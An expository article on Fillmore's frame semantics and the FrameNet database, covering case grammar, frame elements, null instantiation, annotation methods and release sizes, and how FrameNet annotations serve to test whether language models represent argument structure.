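# Frame semantics and FrameNet as a test of whether language models represent argument structure

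## What is a semantic frame, and why did Fillmore replace general roles with it?

Frame semantics is a theory of word meaning that the American linguist Charles J. Fillmore (1929–2014) developed between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Fillmore claimed that people understand a word by relating it to its frame, a type of situation they already know, and to the participants in that situation. Someone with no idea of buying and selling could memorise a definition of *price* and still not know what a price is. Since 1997, the FrameNet project at Berkeley has been turning the theory into a database of frames, words and hand-labelled English sentences. AI researchers now use those sentences to test how well language models identify who did what to whom.

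When Kim hands Sascha ten dollars and leaves with a book, an English speaker can report the event as *Kim bought the book from Sascha*, *Sascha sold Kim the book*, *Kim paid Sascha ten dollars* or *The book cost Kim ten dollars*. Each sentence has a predicate, the word that names the event or relation (here always the verb), and arguments, the phrases that name the things taking part. The part each argument plays in the event is its semantic role. Kim's role is the same in all four sentences because Kim always gives up money and gets a book. A word's argument structure is the set of roles it takes and the way they appear in the grammar of the sentence. With *buy*, the buyer is the subject and the seller comes after *from*. With *sell*, the seller is the subject, and the buyer either follows the verb directly or comes after *to*.

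Linguists of the 1960s often represented a verb and its arguments in a notation borrowed from logic, with a predicate followed by an ordered list of arguments, as in buy(Kim, book, Sascha) and sell(Sascha, book, Kim). In *Encounters with Language* (2012), Fillmore recalled his unease with this notation. An argument's position in the list means nothing by itself. The buyer is the first argument of *buy* but the third argument of *sell*, and even the arguments of a single verb can change order, as in *He blamed the accident on me* and *He blamed me for the accident*. The schoolroom rule that the subject names the doer and the object names the thing affected doesn't solve the problem either, since in *He strikes me as a fool* the subject need not have done anything to anyone. Fillmore wanted a way to state that two arguments have the same role regardless of their position.

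### Deep cases

Fillmore first proposed a short list of roles, the deep cases, that would serve for every verb in every language in his 1968 paper "The Case for Case". *FrameNet at 25* (Boas, Ruppenhofer and Baker, 2024), a history of the project, illustrates the idea with *The janitor will open the door with this key*. The janitor is the Agentive, typically a living being who starts the action. The door is the Objective, the thing the action affects, and the key is the Instrumental. The original list also had a Dative, a Factitive (for things the action brings into being) and a Locative. Fillmore defined the cases without reference to particular verbs. Each argument had to have exactly one case, and no case could be broken down into smaller parts.

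The attraction of the scheme shows up with the verb *open*, which appears in four patterns:

- *The door opened.*
- *The key opened the door.*
- *I opened the door.*
- *I opened the door with the key.*

Fillmore accounted for these by ranking the cases, Agent above Instrument above Object, and making the highest-ranking case present the subject. If there is only an Object, the door is the subject. If there is also an Instrument, the key is the subject. If there is an Agent too, the Agent is the subject and the key appears in a phrase with *with*. The dictionary entry for *open* then has to record only which cases the verb requires and which it allows, because general rules of grammar determine the rest. The same small set of roles also helped explain facts about other languages. Baker (2014), in *FrameNet*, mentions differences in how languages mark subjects and objects, and the way Japanese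 speakers leave subjects out.

Fillmore knew that the list of general roles left out information, and at first he thought this was an advantage. In a 1969 paper that Baker quotes, he observed that *rob* and *steal* involve a culprit, a loser and some loot, but called "this sort of detail" unnecessary. He treated the culprit of *rob* and the critic of *criticize* as Agents and expected grammatical theory to fix the inventory of such types once and for all, but within a decade he had returned to the more detailed roles.

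### Why the list failed

Nobody could find a principled way to decide how many deep cases there were. Fillmore started with a handful, and other researchers, including the computer scientist John Sowa, proposed much longer lists to describe more kinds of event. But each added role weakened the claim that the roles were a small universal set.

There were also no systematic tests for telling one case from another. In *The noise scared me*, the noise brings about a change, like an Agent, but it has no intentions and nobody is using it as an instrument. Fillmore came to label it a Stimulus, with *me* as the Experiencer. That is a sensible description, but a linguist who extended the Agent role to cover noises could not be proved wrong.

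The rule that each argument has only one role also failed, and Boas and colleagues trace objections to it back to 1972. When Kim buys a book from Sascha, for example, Kim acts and also ends up with the book, so Kim could be called both Agent and recipient. Sascha gives up the book and receives the money. A single label for either of them would leave out part of what happened.

Some verbs fitted none of the cases, and Baker gives *resemble* and *replace* as examples. If Kim resembles Sascha, neither of them does anything or undergoes anything. *Replace* poses a harder problem, which Fillmore illustrated with *Today I finally replaced that bicycle that got stolen a year ago*. The stolen bicycle is the object of the verb, so it should have a role in the event, but it was not there today and may no longer have existed. Something counts as a replacement because an old thing went missing or wore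 out and a new thing took its place. The stolen bicycle is in the sentence because it is part of that sequence of events, so one has to start from the sequence to find the roles of *replace*.

Case grammar also had no way to record some relations between verbs that any speaker of English can recognise. In his 1982 paper "Frame semantics" (reprinted in Geeraerts 2006, *Cognitive Linguistics*), Fillmore complained that sorting verbs by their case patterns separated *buy* from *sell*, *rob* from *steal*, and *enjoy* from *amuse*.

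By 1977 Fillmore had more or less stopped defending his list of general roles. He compared himself to someone who finds that the box marked "miscellaneous" holds more of his notes than all the other boxes combined. "There were just too many things I could not account for," he wrote, in a passage that Boas and colleagues quote.

### Situations first, roles second

Case grammar had defined types of situation by combining roles. Agent, Instrument and Object together made a caused change, while Object, Path and Goal made a movement. Fillmore's solution was to reverse this order, describing the situation first and then deriving the roles from it.

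Fillmore had already tried something similar in a 1971 paper on verbs of judging. He analyzed *accuse* and *criticize* using the same scene, which has a Judge, a Defendant and a Situation that the Judge has an opinion about. The verbs differ in what the speaker takes for granted. Someone who says that Kim accused Sascha of breaking the vase takes it as given that breaking the vase was bad, and reports Kim's claim that Sascha did it. Someone who says that Kim criticized Sascha for breaking the vase takes it as given that Sascha did it, and reports Kim's view that it was bad. A list of roles cannot express this difference, because both verbs have the same roles. Other linguists attacked the details of the analysis, as Fillmore acknowledged, but the method survived.

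Fillmore extended it in several papers in the late 1970s. In a 1976 paper he drew on European research into semantic fields, which are groups of related words such as *knife*, *fork* and *spoon* or the days of the week. According to an obituary in Common Dreams (2014), he added the proposal that such groups rest on organised mental structures of common experience, and that every word in every language gets its meaning from its place in such a structure. In 1977 he summarised this by saying that meaning is "relativized to scenes".

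The 1976 paper already had "frame semantics" in its title, and the 1982 paper gave the standard definition. A frame is a system of concepts so connected that "to understand any one of them you have to understand the whole structure". When a speaker mentions one of the concepts, the others automatically become available to the hearer. Fillmore meant "frame" to cover what other fields had called schemas, scripts, scenarios or folk theories. He described the 1982 paper as a set of warnings about what a theory of meaning would have to handle, and not yet as such a theory.

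Fillmore still thought that something like the deep cases explained the basic grammar of clauses, such as which argument becomes the subject, but they could not describe what a clause with a particular verb means. Baker, who worked with him on FrameNet from 1997, therefore warns against reading frame semantics as a rejection of case grammar. In Baker's account, the general roles turned out to be generalisations over a much larger set of specific ones. Buyer, Judge and culprit, for example, are all agents of a sort, but each is also a more specific role.

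### The commercial transaction frame

Fillmore's best-known example is the one that opened this section. The frame contains a Buyer who has money and wants goods, a Seller who has goods and wants money, the Goods, and the Money. Many English words draw on this scene, and speakers emphasize different participants depending on which word they choose.

| Word | Example | Put forward | Left in the background |
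|---|---|---|---|
| *buy* | *Kim bought the book.* | Buyer, Goods | Seller, Money |
| *sell* | *Sascha sold the book.* | Seller, Goods | Buyer, Money |
| *pay* | *Kim paid Sascha ten dollars.* | Buyer, Money, Seller | Goods |
| *cost* | *The book cost ten dollars.* | Goods, Money | Buyer, Seller |
| *expensive* | *The book was expensive.* | Goods, Money (as a high amount) | Buyer, Seller |

Fillmore analysed *buy*, *sell* and *pay* in 1982, and Boas and colleagues analysed *expensive*. Fillmore listed *cost* as a member of the family but did not analyse it, though its behaviour is easy to check. A speaker can include the Buyer (*The book cost Kim ten dollars*), but the verb has no slot for the Seller.

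The participants a verb puts forward are the ones a speaker has to mention. In an active sentence, *buy* needs a Buyer and some Goods, but the speaker can omit the Seller and the Money. *Sell* needs a Seller and some Goods. The omitted participants are still part of the meaning. A listener who hears only *Kim bought the book* knows that somebody sold it and that it had a price, and can sensibly ask "Who from?" or "How much?" A listener who hears *Kim found the book* has no reason to ask either question. A list of the phrases in the sentence would not include these omitted participants, and their presence in the meaning is a good part of what Fillmore meant by saying that a word evokes its whole frame.

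With a little elaboration, the frame covers far more than verbs. *Change* is the difference between what the customer hands over and the price. If the payment is spread over time, the frame also covers *credit*, *debt* and *owe*. If the owner of the goods is not the person who handles the sale, it covers *clerk* and *broker*. *What is Frame Semantics?* lists these and other words.

Richard Hudson, in *Buying and Selling in Word Grammar*, agrees with Fillmore that these verbs need frames for their definition but argues that a single frame is too few. His analysis also uses frames for trading, giving, getting, using and consuming, which combine differently in each verb. FrameNet's editors also ended up with several frames, a general one for commerce and separate ones for buying and selling. The old question of how many roles there are has therefore become a question of how many frames there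 are and where each one ends. This is less of a problem, because frame semantics never required frames to be few or universal, but two careful analysts can still divide the same vocabulary into different frames.

### How much of the world belongs in a word

Commerce is an easy case because its participants are people and objects one could point to, but other words depend on institutions. Boas and colleagues report Fillmore's discussion of *alimony*, which nobody can interpret without knowing something about marriage, legal acts and money. Alimony and a birthday present may consist of identical banknotes, but the money is alimony because two people used to be married and the law obliges one of them to pay the other.

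Sometimes two words refer to the same thing and differ only in the frame. *Land* and *ground* both name the dry surface of the earth, but *land* contrasts it with the sea and *ground* contrasts it with the air. Saying that a bird spends its life on the land therefore implies that it does not swim, while saying that it spends its life on the ground implies that it does not fly. The same holds for judgments of character. If Kim says that Sascha is stingy, a friend who replies *He's not stingy, he's generous* accepts Kim's scale but disputes where Sascha falls on it. A friend who replies *He's not stingy, he's thrifty* rejects the scale and treats Sascha's handling of money as a matter of good management rather than of how he treats other people.

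Many semanticists would object to this because traditional theories separate the dictionary from the encyclopedia. In these theories, a dictionary entry should contain what a speaker knows about the word, ideally just enough to distinguish it from every other word. Facts about the things the word applies to belong in the encyclopedia. Frame semantics appears to put those facts in the dictionary. If the meaning of *alimony* includes marriage and the courts, it is hard to see why it would exclude the history of divorce law.

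Fillmore addressed the objection in the 1982 paper, using *carpenter* as the test case. Communities have people who make things out of wood for a living, with particular tools, and English speakers call these people carpenters. Fillmore saw no point in separating the facts that belong to the concept from those that happen to be true of the people. But he accepted that some facts about carpenters, such as their wages, union membership and work-related diseases, are not part of what the word means.

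Elsewhere in the paper he gave a better argument, from the word *orphan*. An orphan can be defined as a child whose parents are dead. That definition doesn't say at what age a person stops being an orphan, yet speakers don't use the word for a man in his twenties. They know a society would want the category because children need care, parents normally provide it, and somebody else has to when the parents are dead. A man in his twenties can look after himself. Background knowledge therefore determines whether the word applies, which a dictionary entry was supposed to do by itself. The same knowledge explains the old joke about the young man on trial for murdering his parents who begs the court for mercy because he is an orphan.

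This answers the objection that background knowledge does not belong in a theory of meaning, but it does not settle how much to include. Most readers will agree with where Fillmore drew the line between woodworking and wages, but he gave no test for harder cases. Some of his successors have stopped looking for the line. Evans and Green (2006) treat Fillmore's frames, together with a related notion from the linguist Ronald Langacker, as the basis of an openly encyclopaedic theory of meaning. This matters for any frame-based test of a language model, because a system that correctly picks out the Buyer in a sentence may be relying on the grammar of *buy*, on what it has learned about shops, or on both.

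Fillmore distinguished frames that the words of a text evoke from frames that a reader brings to it, and this distinction makes such tests practical. For example, a traditional Japanese letter opens with a remark on the season. No word in the opening line stands for this custom, so a reader has to know it already to understand why the line mentions leaves on the garden floor. In his retrospective, Fillmore explained that frame semantics is mainly concerned with frames that have a clear link to particular words or constructions, which are the ones an annotator can mark in a sentence.

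### Language models and how to test them

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict words, usually the next word and in some older models a missing one. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Ordinary text has no labels such as Buyer or Agent, so researchers need experiments to find out whether a model has learned to represent argument structure. The simplest is to prompt the model with a sentence, instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, and check its answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the weights. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on labelled sentences and then test it on new ones. This usually raises scores, though part of the gain may reflect the extra training rather than what the model had already learned from text.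 Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict, for example, which phrase is the Buyer from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but finding out whether the model uses it takes a further experiment.

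## What does FrameNet record about a word and a sentence?

FrameNet turns Fillmore's frames into entries that a person or a program can look up. The entry for the Revenge frame starts with a definition in ordinary English. An Avenger inflicts a Punishment on an Offender in response to an earlier Injury that the Offender did to an Injured_party. The Avenger need not be the Injured_party, and somebody's opinion, rather than the law, justifies the Punishment. The capitalised words are the frame elements, FrameNet's version of semantic roles, and each has its own short definition. The entry then lists words that evoke the frame, including *avenge*, *get even*, *retaliate*, *vengeance* and *vindictive*. The project's manual, *FrameNet II* (Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2016), uses Revenge as its running example, and most other frames have entries of the same kind.

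### Lexical units

Each item on the list is a lexical unit, which is a word in one of its senses, paired with the frame that sense evokes. A word with several senses therefore usually appears in several frames. *Bake*, for example, counts as three lexical units. In *Michelle baked the potatoes for 45 minutes* it evokes Apply_heat, in which a cook heats some food. In *Michelle baked her mother a cake* it evokes Cooking_creation, because the baking creates the cake. In *The potatoes have to bake for more than 30 minutes* it evokes Absorb_heat, which describes what happens to the food and leaves out the cook.

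Separating senses in this way also lets FrameNet record the grammar of each one separately. Johnson and Fillmore's *The FrameNet tagset for frame-semantic and syntactic coding of predicate-argument structure* gives the example of *argue*, which can mean asserting something (the Statement frame) or having a dispute with somebody (the Conversation frame). By their account, only the Statement sense takes a clause with *that*. WordNet, a database that groups words by synonymy, listed both senses with the same sentence patterns.

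FrameNet's editors put two words in the same frame only if the words have the same frame elements and present the situation from the same point of view. *Buy* and *sell* have separate frames because their points of view differ. Words with opposite meanings can share a frame, as in the pairs *love*/*hate*, *high*/*low* and *praise*/*criticize*. The editors can add a tag for positive or negative judgement, but they have not added it everywhere it would apply. A language model that gives the right frame for *hate* has therefore shown that it represents the kind of situation the word describes, but not that it can tell hating from loving.

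### Core elements and the rest

FrameNet classifies the elements of the Revenge frame by how closely they belong to it. Avenger, Offender, Injury, Injured_party and Punishment are core elements, because there is no revenge without them and together they distinguish revenge from other events. Elements such as Time and Place belong less closely to the frame.

The editors also look for grammatical evidence that an element is core. One sign is that speakers always have to mention it, as with the second party to *resemble*. Another is that hearers look for a particular filler when it is missing. *John arrived* makes sense only if the context supplies the place, so the Goal of *arrive* is core. An element is also core if its role depends entirely on the word that evokes the frame. The *on* in *depend on* is unrelated in meaning to the *on* in *on the table*, so a hearer has to know the verb to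 interpret the phrase. Hearers also need the verb to interpret subjects and objects, since a phrase in subject position could have almost any role.

Time, Place and Manner are peripheral elements, which add detail to the event and fit nearly any frame. An example is *immediately* in *The bereaved family retaliated immediately*. Extra-thematic elements introduce another event or situation. In *Thou shalt not exact revenge twice for the same offense*, *twice* counts acts of revenge and is not part of any single act. Ruppenhofer and colleagues treat it as belonging to a separate frame, Iteration. They treat *me* in *Lennert cooked me dinner* similarly, since cooking does not need a beneficiary.

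The editors do not always follow the tests. *Open* can have an instrument as its subject, as in *The key Bill gave him opened the door*, so by the tests Instrument should be a core element of its frame, and of many others. Ruppenhofer and colleagues admit that they mostly ignore this. They reason that a general rule of English lets instruments be subjects, that Japanese rarely allows such subjects, and that a frame should not have to repeat the rules of one language. Fillmore's ranking of cases was a general rule of this kind.

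Core elements can also depend on one another. Verbs of motion have a Source, a Path and a Goal, but one of the three is enough for a complete sentence, as in *Elaine walked to Monterey*. FrameNet records such a group as a core set. Other elements exclude each other, which a simple list of a verb's roles would not show. A sentence about tying can have an Item and a Goal (*The robbers tied Paul to his chair*) or a single plural element, Items (*The robbers tied his ankles together*), but not both.

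### How frames connect

FrameNet connects its frames with nine kinds of relation.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | One frame is a kind of another | Commerce_buy is a kind of Getting |
| Perspective_on | One frame presents a neutral scene from one side | Hiring presents Employment_start from the employer's side |
| Using | One frame takes another as background | Speed takes Motion as background |
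| Subframe | One frame is part of a larger event | Trial is part of Criminal_process |
| Precedes | One part of an event comes before another | Fall_asleep comes before Sleep |
| Causative_of | One frame adds a cause to another | *Raise* adds a cause to *rise* |
| Inchoative_of | One frame is the change that leads to a state | *Rise* is the change that leads to *high* |
| Metaphor | People understand one frame partly through another | In *The judge was not moved by the argument*, persuasion is a kind of pushing |
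| See_also | Readers might confuse the two frames | Scrutiny and Seeking |

Most of these relations also pair up the elements of the two frames. The Buyer of Commerce_buy corresponds to the Recipient of Getting, which is how FrameNet records that people who buy something get it. The Self_mover of *march* corresponds to the Agent of Intentionally_act, the frame for *do*. FrameNet therefore still has general roles like Agent, near the top of the network, and specific roles inherit from them. A specific frame can also narrow what it inherits. The Killing frame has both a Killer and a Cause, because either a person or an event can kill. Execution inherits from Killing but keeps only the Killer, which it renames Executioner.

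The Perspective_on relation links the frames for *buy* and *sell* to a neutral frame, Commerce_goods-transfer, because whenever somebody buys something, somebody else sells it. The two verbs are still not interchangeable. *These skateboards are easy to sell* is about the shopkeeper's effort, while *These skateboards are easy to buy* is about the customer's. Boas and colleagues point out that *quit* and *fire* do not form such a pair. Either the employee or the employer can end a job without the other's consent, so quitting and firing are different events. FrameNet links both to Employment_end with the looser Using relation.

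The editors built this network mostly by starting with groups of words and then looking for more general frames above them. Some of the general frames have no lexical units and serve to connect other frames. Boas and colleagues count 149 such frames out of 1,224.

### Annotating one sentence

The database also contains sentences in which annotators have marked the phrases that express frame elements. They work on one frame-evoking word, the target, at a time. For each phrase that belongs to the target, they record in separate layers its frame element, its phrase type (such as noun phrase or prepositional phrase), and its grammatical function, which is its grammatical relation to the target. For verbs, the possible functions are External (roughly, the subject), Object, and Dependent, which covers everything else. FrameNet doesn't need separate labels for obligatory and optional phrases, because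 the distinction between core and other frame elements already covers most of that difference.

*In 431 B.C., Athens began a war with Sparta* has two targets. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (Devasier, Mediratta and Li, 2025) assigns *began* to the frame Activity_start, with the elements Time, Agent and Activity, and *war* to Hostile_encounter, in which the opposing parties are Side_1 and Side_2. Under FrameNet's rules, the three layers are as follows.

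| Phrase | With *began* as target | With *war* as target |
|---|---|---|
| *In 431 B.C.* | Time, prepositional phrase, Dependent | No label |
| *Athens* | Agent, noun phrase, External | Side_1, noun phrase, External |
| *a war with Sparta* | Activity, noun phrase, Object | Contains the target |
| *with Sparta* | Part of the Activity | Side_2, prepositional phrase, Dependent |

Athens is the Agent of *began* and one side in the war. Sparta is the other side in the war, but it has no role of its own in Activity_start, where it is only part of the description of what Athens began. Sparta's role in the sentence therefore depends on which target is meant. The date *In 431 B.C.* belongs only to *began*, since the war lasted until 404 B.C.

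*Athens* needs a label for *war* even though it is outside the phrase *a war with Sparta*. FrameNet allows this when the verb governing a noun guarantees that the verb's subject takes part in what the noun describes. For example, in *Pa gave her a lecture*, *gave* doesn't describe handing over an object, and annotators label *Pa* as the Speaker of the lecture. *Began* has more meaning than *gave* does in that sentence, but it connects Athens to the war in the same way.

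The choice of frame also affects how specific the labels are. Side_1 and Side_2, the labels in Hostile_encounter, do not identify an aggressor. In *Athens attacked Sparta*, however, the target *attacked* evokes Attack, a perspective on Hostile_encounter, so Athens is the Assailant and Sparta the Victim.

Sometimes a single phrase expresses two elements of the same frame. In *We ousted the mayor*, *the mayor* identifies both the person who lost the job and the job. Case grammar allowed only one role per argument, but FrameNet's annotators can put a second label on an extra layer. They don't always do so, and which label should be the main one can be debatable. *The NLTK FrameNet API* (2017), a paper on software for browsing the database, illustrates the annotation of nouns with *Snape's revenge on Harry*, labeling Snape as the Injured_party and Harry as the Offender. But Snape is also the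 one taking revenge, so "Avenger" would also be a reasonable answer from a model.

### From *risk* to valence patterns

The method of pairing roles with grammar goes back to work that Fillmore did with the lexicographer Sue Atkins before FrameNet existed. In a 1992 paper, "Toward a frame-based lexicon", they studied *risk* and related words such as *danger*, *peril* and *venture* in a corpus of 25 million words. Only someone who knows that the future is uncertain, and that some possible futures are unwelcome, can understand these words. According to Boas and colleagues, Fillmore and Atkins divided the background into these categories:

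- Chance, the uncertainty about the future
- Harm, the unwelcome thing that might happen
- Victim, the person who would suffer it
- Valued Object, a possession of the Victim that is in danger
- Deed, the act that creates the risk
- Situation, the circumstances in which someone is at risk

*Risk* was a good test because its object can belong to three of these categories. The object is the Valued Object in *Kim risked her savings*, the Harm in *Kim risked losing everything*, and the Deed in *Kim risked opening a shop*. A Valued Object is a thing, so it has to be a noun phrase, whereas a Harm or a Deed can be a phrase with an *-ing* verb. *Losing everything* and *opening a shop* have the same grammatical form, so to tell them apart a reader has to know that people fear losing everything and choose to open shops.

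Fillmore and Atkins found 21 patterns for the verb *risk*. In one, the Valued Object is the direct object and the Situation is in a prepositional phrase, as in *He was being asked to risk his good name on the battlefield of politics*. Their descriptions combined meaning and grammar. FrameNet divides the two among its three layers, so users can sort and count them separately.

In FrameNet, this sense of *risk* evokes the frame Run_risk. Fillmore and Atkins's Valued Object is now called the Asset, and their Deed is now the Action. Boas and colleagues give two sentences from the entry, with the layers shown below.

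| Sentence | Protagonist | Asset | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *He was risking his life by throwing it into the street* | *He*: noun phrase, External | *his life*: noun phrase, Object | *by throwing it into the street*: phrase with *by*, Dependent |
| *A concierge is not going to risk his reputation on recommending a poor restaurant* | *A concierge*: noun phrase, External | *his reputation*: noun phrase, Object | *on recommending a poor restaurant*: phrase with *on*, Dependent |

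A valence pattern consists of the labels on an annotated sentence, without the words. Software collects the labels from every annotated sentence for a lexical unit and groups the sentences that have the same set of frame elements. Within each group, every distinct combination of phrase types and grammatical functions is a separate pattern. The two sentences here have the same elements but different prepositions, so they count as two patterns. The same preposition can also mark different roles. Fillmore and Atkins analysed *on the battlefield of politics* as the Situation and *on recommending a poor restaurant* as the Action.

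FrameNet's entries are detailed. For *replace*, a verb that case grammar could not account for, Boas and colleagues count 12 sets of frame elements and 37 ways of expressing them, each with at least one annotated sentence. The core elements are Agent, Old and New. In *Biden replaced Stephen Breyer with Ketanji Brown Jackson*, Biden is the Agent, Breyer is the Old and Jackson is the New. The stolen bicycle in Fillmore's earlier example is also an Old.

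These counts do not show how often people use each pattern. For most entries, annotators choose sentences that illustrate the range of patterns, so a rare pattern may have as many examples as a common one.

### Participants without a phrase

The entry for *replace* has 95 annotations of the Agent, and in 37 of them the sentence has no phrase for the Agent. FrameNet calls this null instantiation, which occurs when a core element is part of the meaning but nothing in the sentence expresses it. Annotators record the missing element and add one of three codes.

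Definite null instantiation means the hearer must be able to work out who or what is missing. In *Smith was surprised when Lowry retaliated for the attack*, Lowry must have retaliated against somebody, and the sentence makes sense only if the context shows who. It may well have been Smith, but Smith could also be a bystander. Annotators therefore mark the Offender as missing and leave *Smith* unlabeled. As Fillmore explained in *Border Conflicts* (2008), they label only phrases in a grammatical construction with the target and ignore what the rest of the text reveals about the event.

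Indefinite null instantiation means that the hearer does not need to identify the omitted element. *Molly rarely eats alone* implies that Molly eats something, but the hearer need not know what. Convention often narrows the possibilities, as in *drinks heavily on weeknights*, where the drink is alcohol.

In constructional null instantiation, the grammar of the sentence permits the omission. An imperative such as *Get even with her for this* leaves out the Avenger, and a passive such as *The bicycle was replaced* leaves out the Agent. Of the 37 missing Agents of *replace*, 34 are constructional and three are indefinite.

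The three codes are based on two different criteria. "Definite" and "indefinite" describe how the hearer interprets the gap, while "constructional" describes what allows it. The missing object is a particular food in the recipe instruction *Cook on low heat until done*, but no particular child in *Have you ever fostered before?* Both gaps get the constructional code, so the code alone does not show whether the hearer has to identify the missing participant.

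Recording missing participants matters for argument structure because verbs with the same participants differ in which ones a speaker may omit. *Eat* and *devour* are in the same frame and both involve something eaten, but *Kim ate* is a normal sentence and *Kim devoured* is not. If annotators recorded only the phrases present in the sentence, *Kim ate* would look like *Kim slept*, with one participant and nothing missing. Johnson and Fillmore describe a similar contrast between *tell* and *speak*. *Pat already told me* leaves out the Message, which the hearer must know. *Speak* also implies that somebody said something, but a sentence with *speak* has no place for a Message.

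Annotators also have to decide whether a participant is missing or was never part of the meaning. Neither *Those boots sell well* nor *The crime rate has increased* mentions anybody doing anything. Ruppenhofer and colleagues say that the first sentence has a missing Seller, because selling well means being easy to sell, and something can be easy only for somebody. They find no missing Agent in the second, and put this use of *increase* in a different frame from the one in *The law has increased the rate*. They use other verbs to answer the possible objection that every increase has a cause. *Gain*, when it is about a value on a scale, describes only increases that happen by themselves, while *lower* describes only decreases that somebody or something brings about. Many languages also mark the difference in the form of the verb. This is good evidence that speakers distinguish the two kinds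 of event, though it leaves open whether a verb like *increase*, which allows both, has two meanings.

FrameNet records that the Offender is missing but does not connect the missing Offender to Smith or to anyone else in the text. Annotators also leave some gaps unmarked on purpose. In *Juan was walking out of the office*, Juan must have been going somewhere, but annotators do not mark the Goal as missing because the Source is enough to satisfy the core set. A language model can also label every phrase correctly without representing the missing participants. In the sentence about Lowry, it would only have to label *Lowry* as the Avenger and *for the attack* as the Injury, which it could do without representing that Lowry retaliated against somebody.

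## How are the annotations made, and how reliable are they?

FrameNet's staff defined its frames and labelled its sentences almost entirely by hand, though they took many definitions of lexical units from a dictionary. One group of researchers drafted the frames, and a second annotated sentences for them. A test built on FrameNet treats these labels as the correct answers, so it matters how the annotators chose them and how often another trained person would have chosen differently.

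### From a group of words to an entry

Work on a frame starts with a hunch that several words describe the same kind of situation. As Boas and colleagues describe it, the researchers then read dozens or hundreds of sentences containing those words, mostly from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English. They sort the sentences into small groups by meaning, merge the groups that are close enough, and draft a definition of the frame and its elements, which they revise as they read more examples.

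To list the frame's lexical units, the editors have to decide which words belong together. Ruppenhofer and colleagues give a checklist. The words should have the same frame elements, point of view and presuppositions, and they should imply the same stages of an event. *Shoot* and *decapitate* need different frames because people sometimes survive being shot. *Receive* and *take* also need different frames because receiving involves a willing giver. Dialect differences don't matter, so *lorry* and *truck* can share a frame. The editors also ask whether one word could roughly replace another in a paraphrase.

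Software then extracts sentences for each lexical unit, and annotators choose about 20 that cover its grammatical patterns. They also read a random sample in case their colleagues overlooked a pattern. According to FrameNet's release notes for version 1.3 (2006), they prefer clear, fairly short sentences with the target in the main clause. They tend to avoid passives, which reveal little about a particular verb because almost all transitive verbs have them. Once they have labelled the sentences, software compiles the valence tables.

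This makes more sense for a dictionary than for a test of argument structure. The subject of a passive sentence is usually not the doer, so passives are a good way to catch a model that simply labels every subject an Agent. The annotators did not follow the preference strictly, and *replace*, for example, has passive examples, but the chosen sentences are still tidier than ordinary English.

### Single examples and running text

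The procedure just described is exemplar annotation, in which each sentence illustrates one lexical unit and the annotators label only that unit's frame elements. *A short while later Joseph had his revenge on Watney's* is an exemplar for the noun *revenge*. The annotators labelled *Joseph* and *his* as the Avenger, *Watney's* as the Offender and *A short while later* as the Time, and they recorded the Injury as missing. The exemplar omits the surrounding text, so a reader cannot look up what Watney's had done to Joseph.

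Since 2004 the staff have also done full-text annotation, in which they work through continuous text and aim to label every frame-evoking word. Researchers building software to label roles had asked for it because they needed training data that looked more like real text. Annotators usually label two to ten targets per sentence, though Boas and colleagues show a sentence with twelve, from a news report about a fire. In that sentence, *said* evokes Statement, with a construction company as the Speaker, and *broke out* evokes Catching_fire. Full-text annotation is harder than exemplar annotation because annotators cannot skip an awkward sentence, and if a word fits no existing frame, they have to create a new one.

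Full-text annotation still leaves gaps. *The NLTK FrameNet API* reproduces a sentence from a Sherlock Holmes story: *They've been looking for him all the time for their revenge, but it is only now that they have begun to find him out*. Annotators marked four targets: *looking*, *revenge*, *begun* and *find out*. They gave no frame to *all the time* or *now*. They assigned *looking* to the Seeking frame, although that frame had no lexical unit for it. Elsewhere in the full texts, some targets have a frame but no labelled frame elements.

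The Brazilian project building a FrameNet for Portuguese defines full-text annotation more narrowly. *Charon* (2022), a paper on the project's annotation software, describes it as covering each word that already has a lexical unit, so a word missing from the lexicon gets no label. Under either definition, a missing label is weak evidence that a word evokes no frame, which makes a model's answers harder to score.

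### Releases and size

Published counts of FrameNet's contents vary, partly because authors describe different releases and partly because they count different things. The release notes are the best source for the early versions. *FrameNet, Frame Structure, and the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (Osswald and Van Valin, 2014) gives rounded figures for release 1.5. The most recent exact totals are in *Berkeley FrameNet Website Migration*, a 2023 grant summary from the US National Science Foundation.

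| Version | Frames | Lexical units | Annotation sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1.2 | 609 | 8,869 | 133,846 |
| Release 1.3 (2006) | 795 | 10,195 | 151,110 |
| Release 1.5 (2010) | More than 1,000 | Almost 12,000 | No figure given |
| Whole database (2023) | 1,224 | 13,687 | 202,978 |

An annotation set is the group of labels for one target in one sentence. FrameNet's website currently reports more than 200,000 annotated sentences, but Boas and colleagues describe the total as 200,000 instances of frames. The second description is more accurate, because a full-text sentence can have ten annotation sets and the number of different sentences must therefore be smaller. Only 1,075 of the 1,224 frames have any lexical units.

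In release 1.3, full-text annotation accounted for 11,671 annotation sets, or 8% of the total. Boas and colleagues put its share at about a third in 2024. A third of the 2023 total would be roughly 68,000 sets, so nearly all the growth since 2006 has come from full-text annotation.

Exemplar annotation has barely grown. In release 1.2, 6,642 lexical units had exemplars, about three-quarters of the total. In release 1.3, 6,815 had them, or two-thirds. According to the release notes, full texts kept turning up new words faster than the staff could find and annotate examples for them. Ruppenhofer and colleagues counted about 7,000 fully annotated lexical units in 2016, out of more than 13,000. Almost half the entries therefore lack the full set of examples that the method calls for.

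### Who looks after the data

FrameNet's data page lists 1.7 as the current release. It was already in use in 2017, so it is at least nine years old. The data on the website are newer, but the staff have not checked them as carefully for completeness and consistency. Two researchers who say they used FrameNet may therefore have used slightly different data if one downloaded the release and the other consulted the website.

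In July 2026 FrameNet's home page was at an address belonging to FrameNet Brasil, the Portuguese-language project at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora, though it still named Collin Baker as project manager. Baker's *Berkeley FrameNet website moving out of ICSI* explains the move. The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley had hosted the project for more than twenty years but decided to give up most of its own computers. The Brazilian team offered to recreate the site on its servers, and the old Berkeley address now redirects there. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded the Berkeley institute $65,037 to move the site to a commercial-style cloud host in the United States and keep it running until at least 2028.

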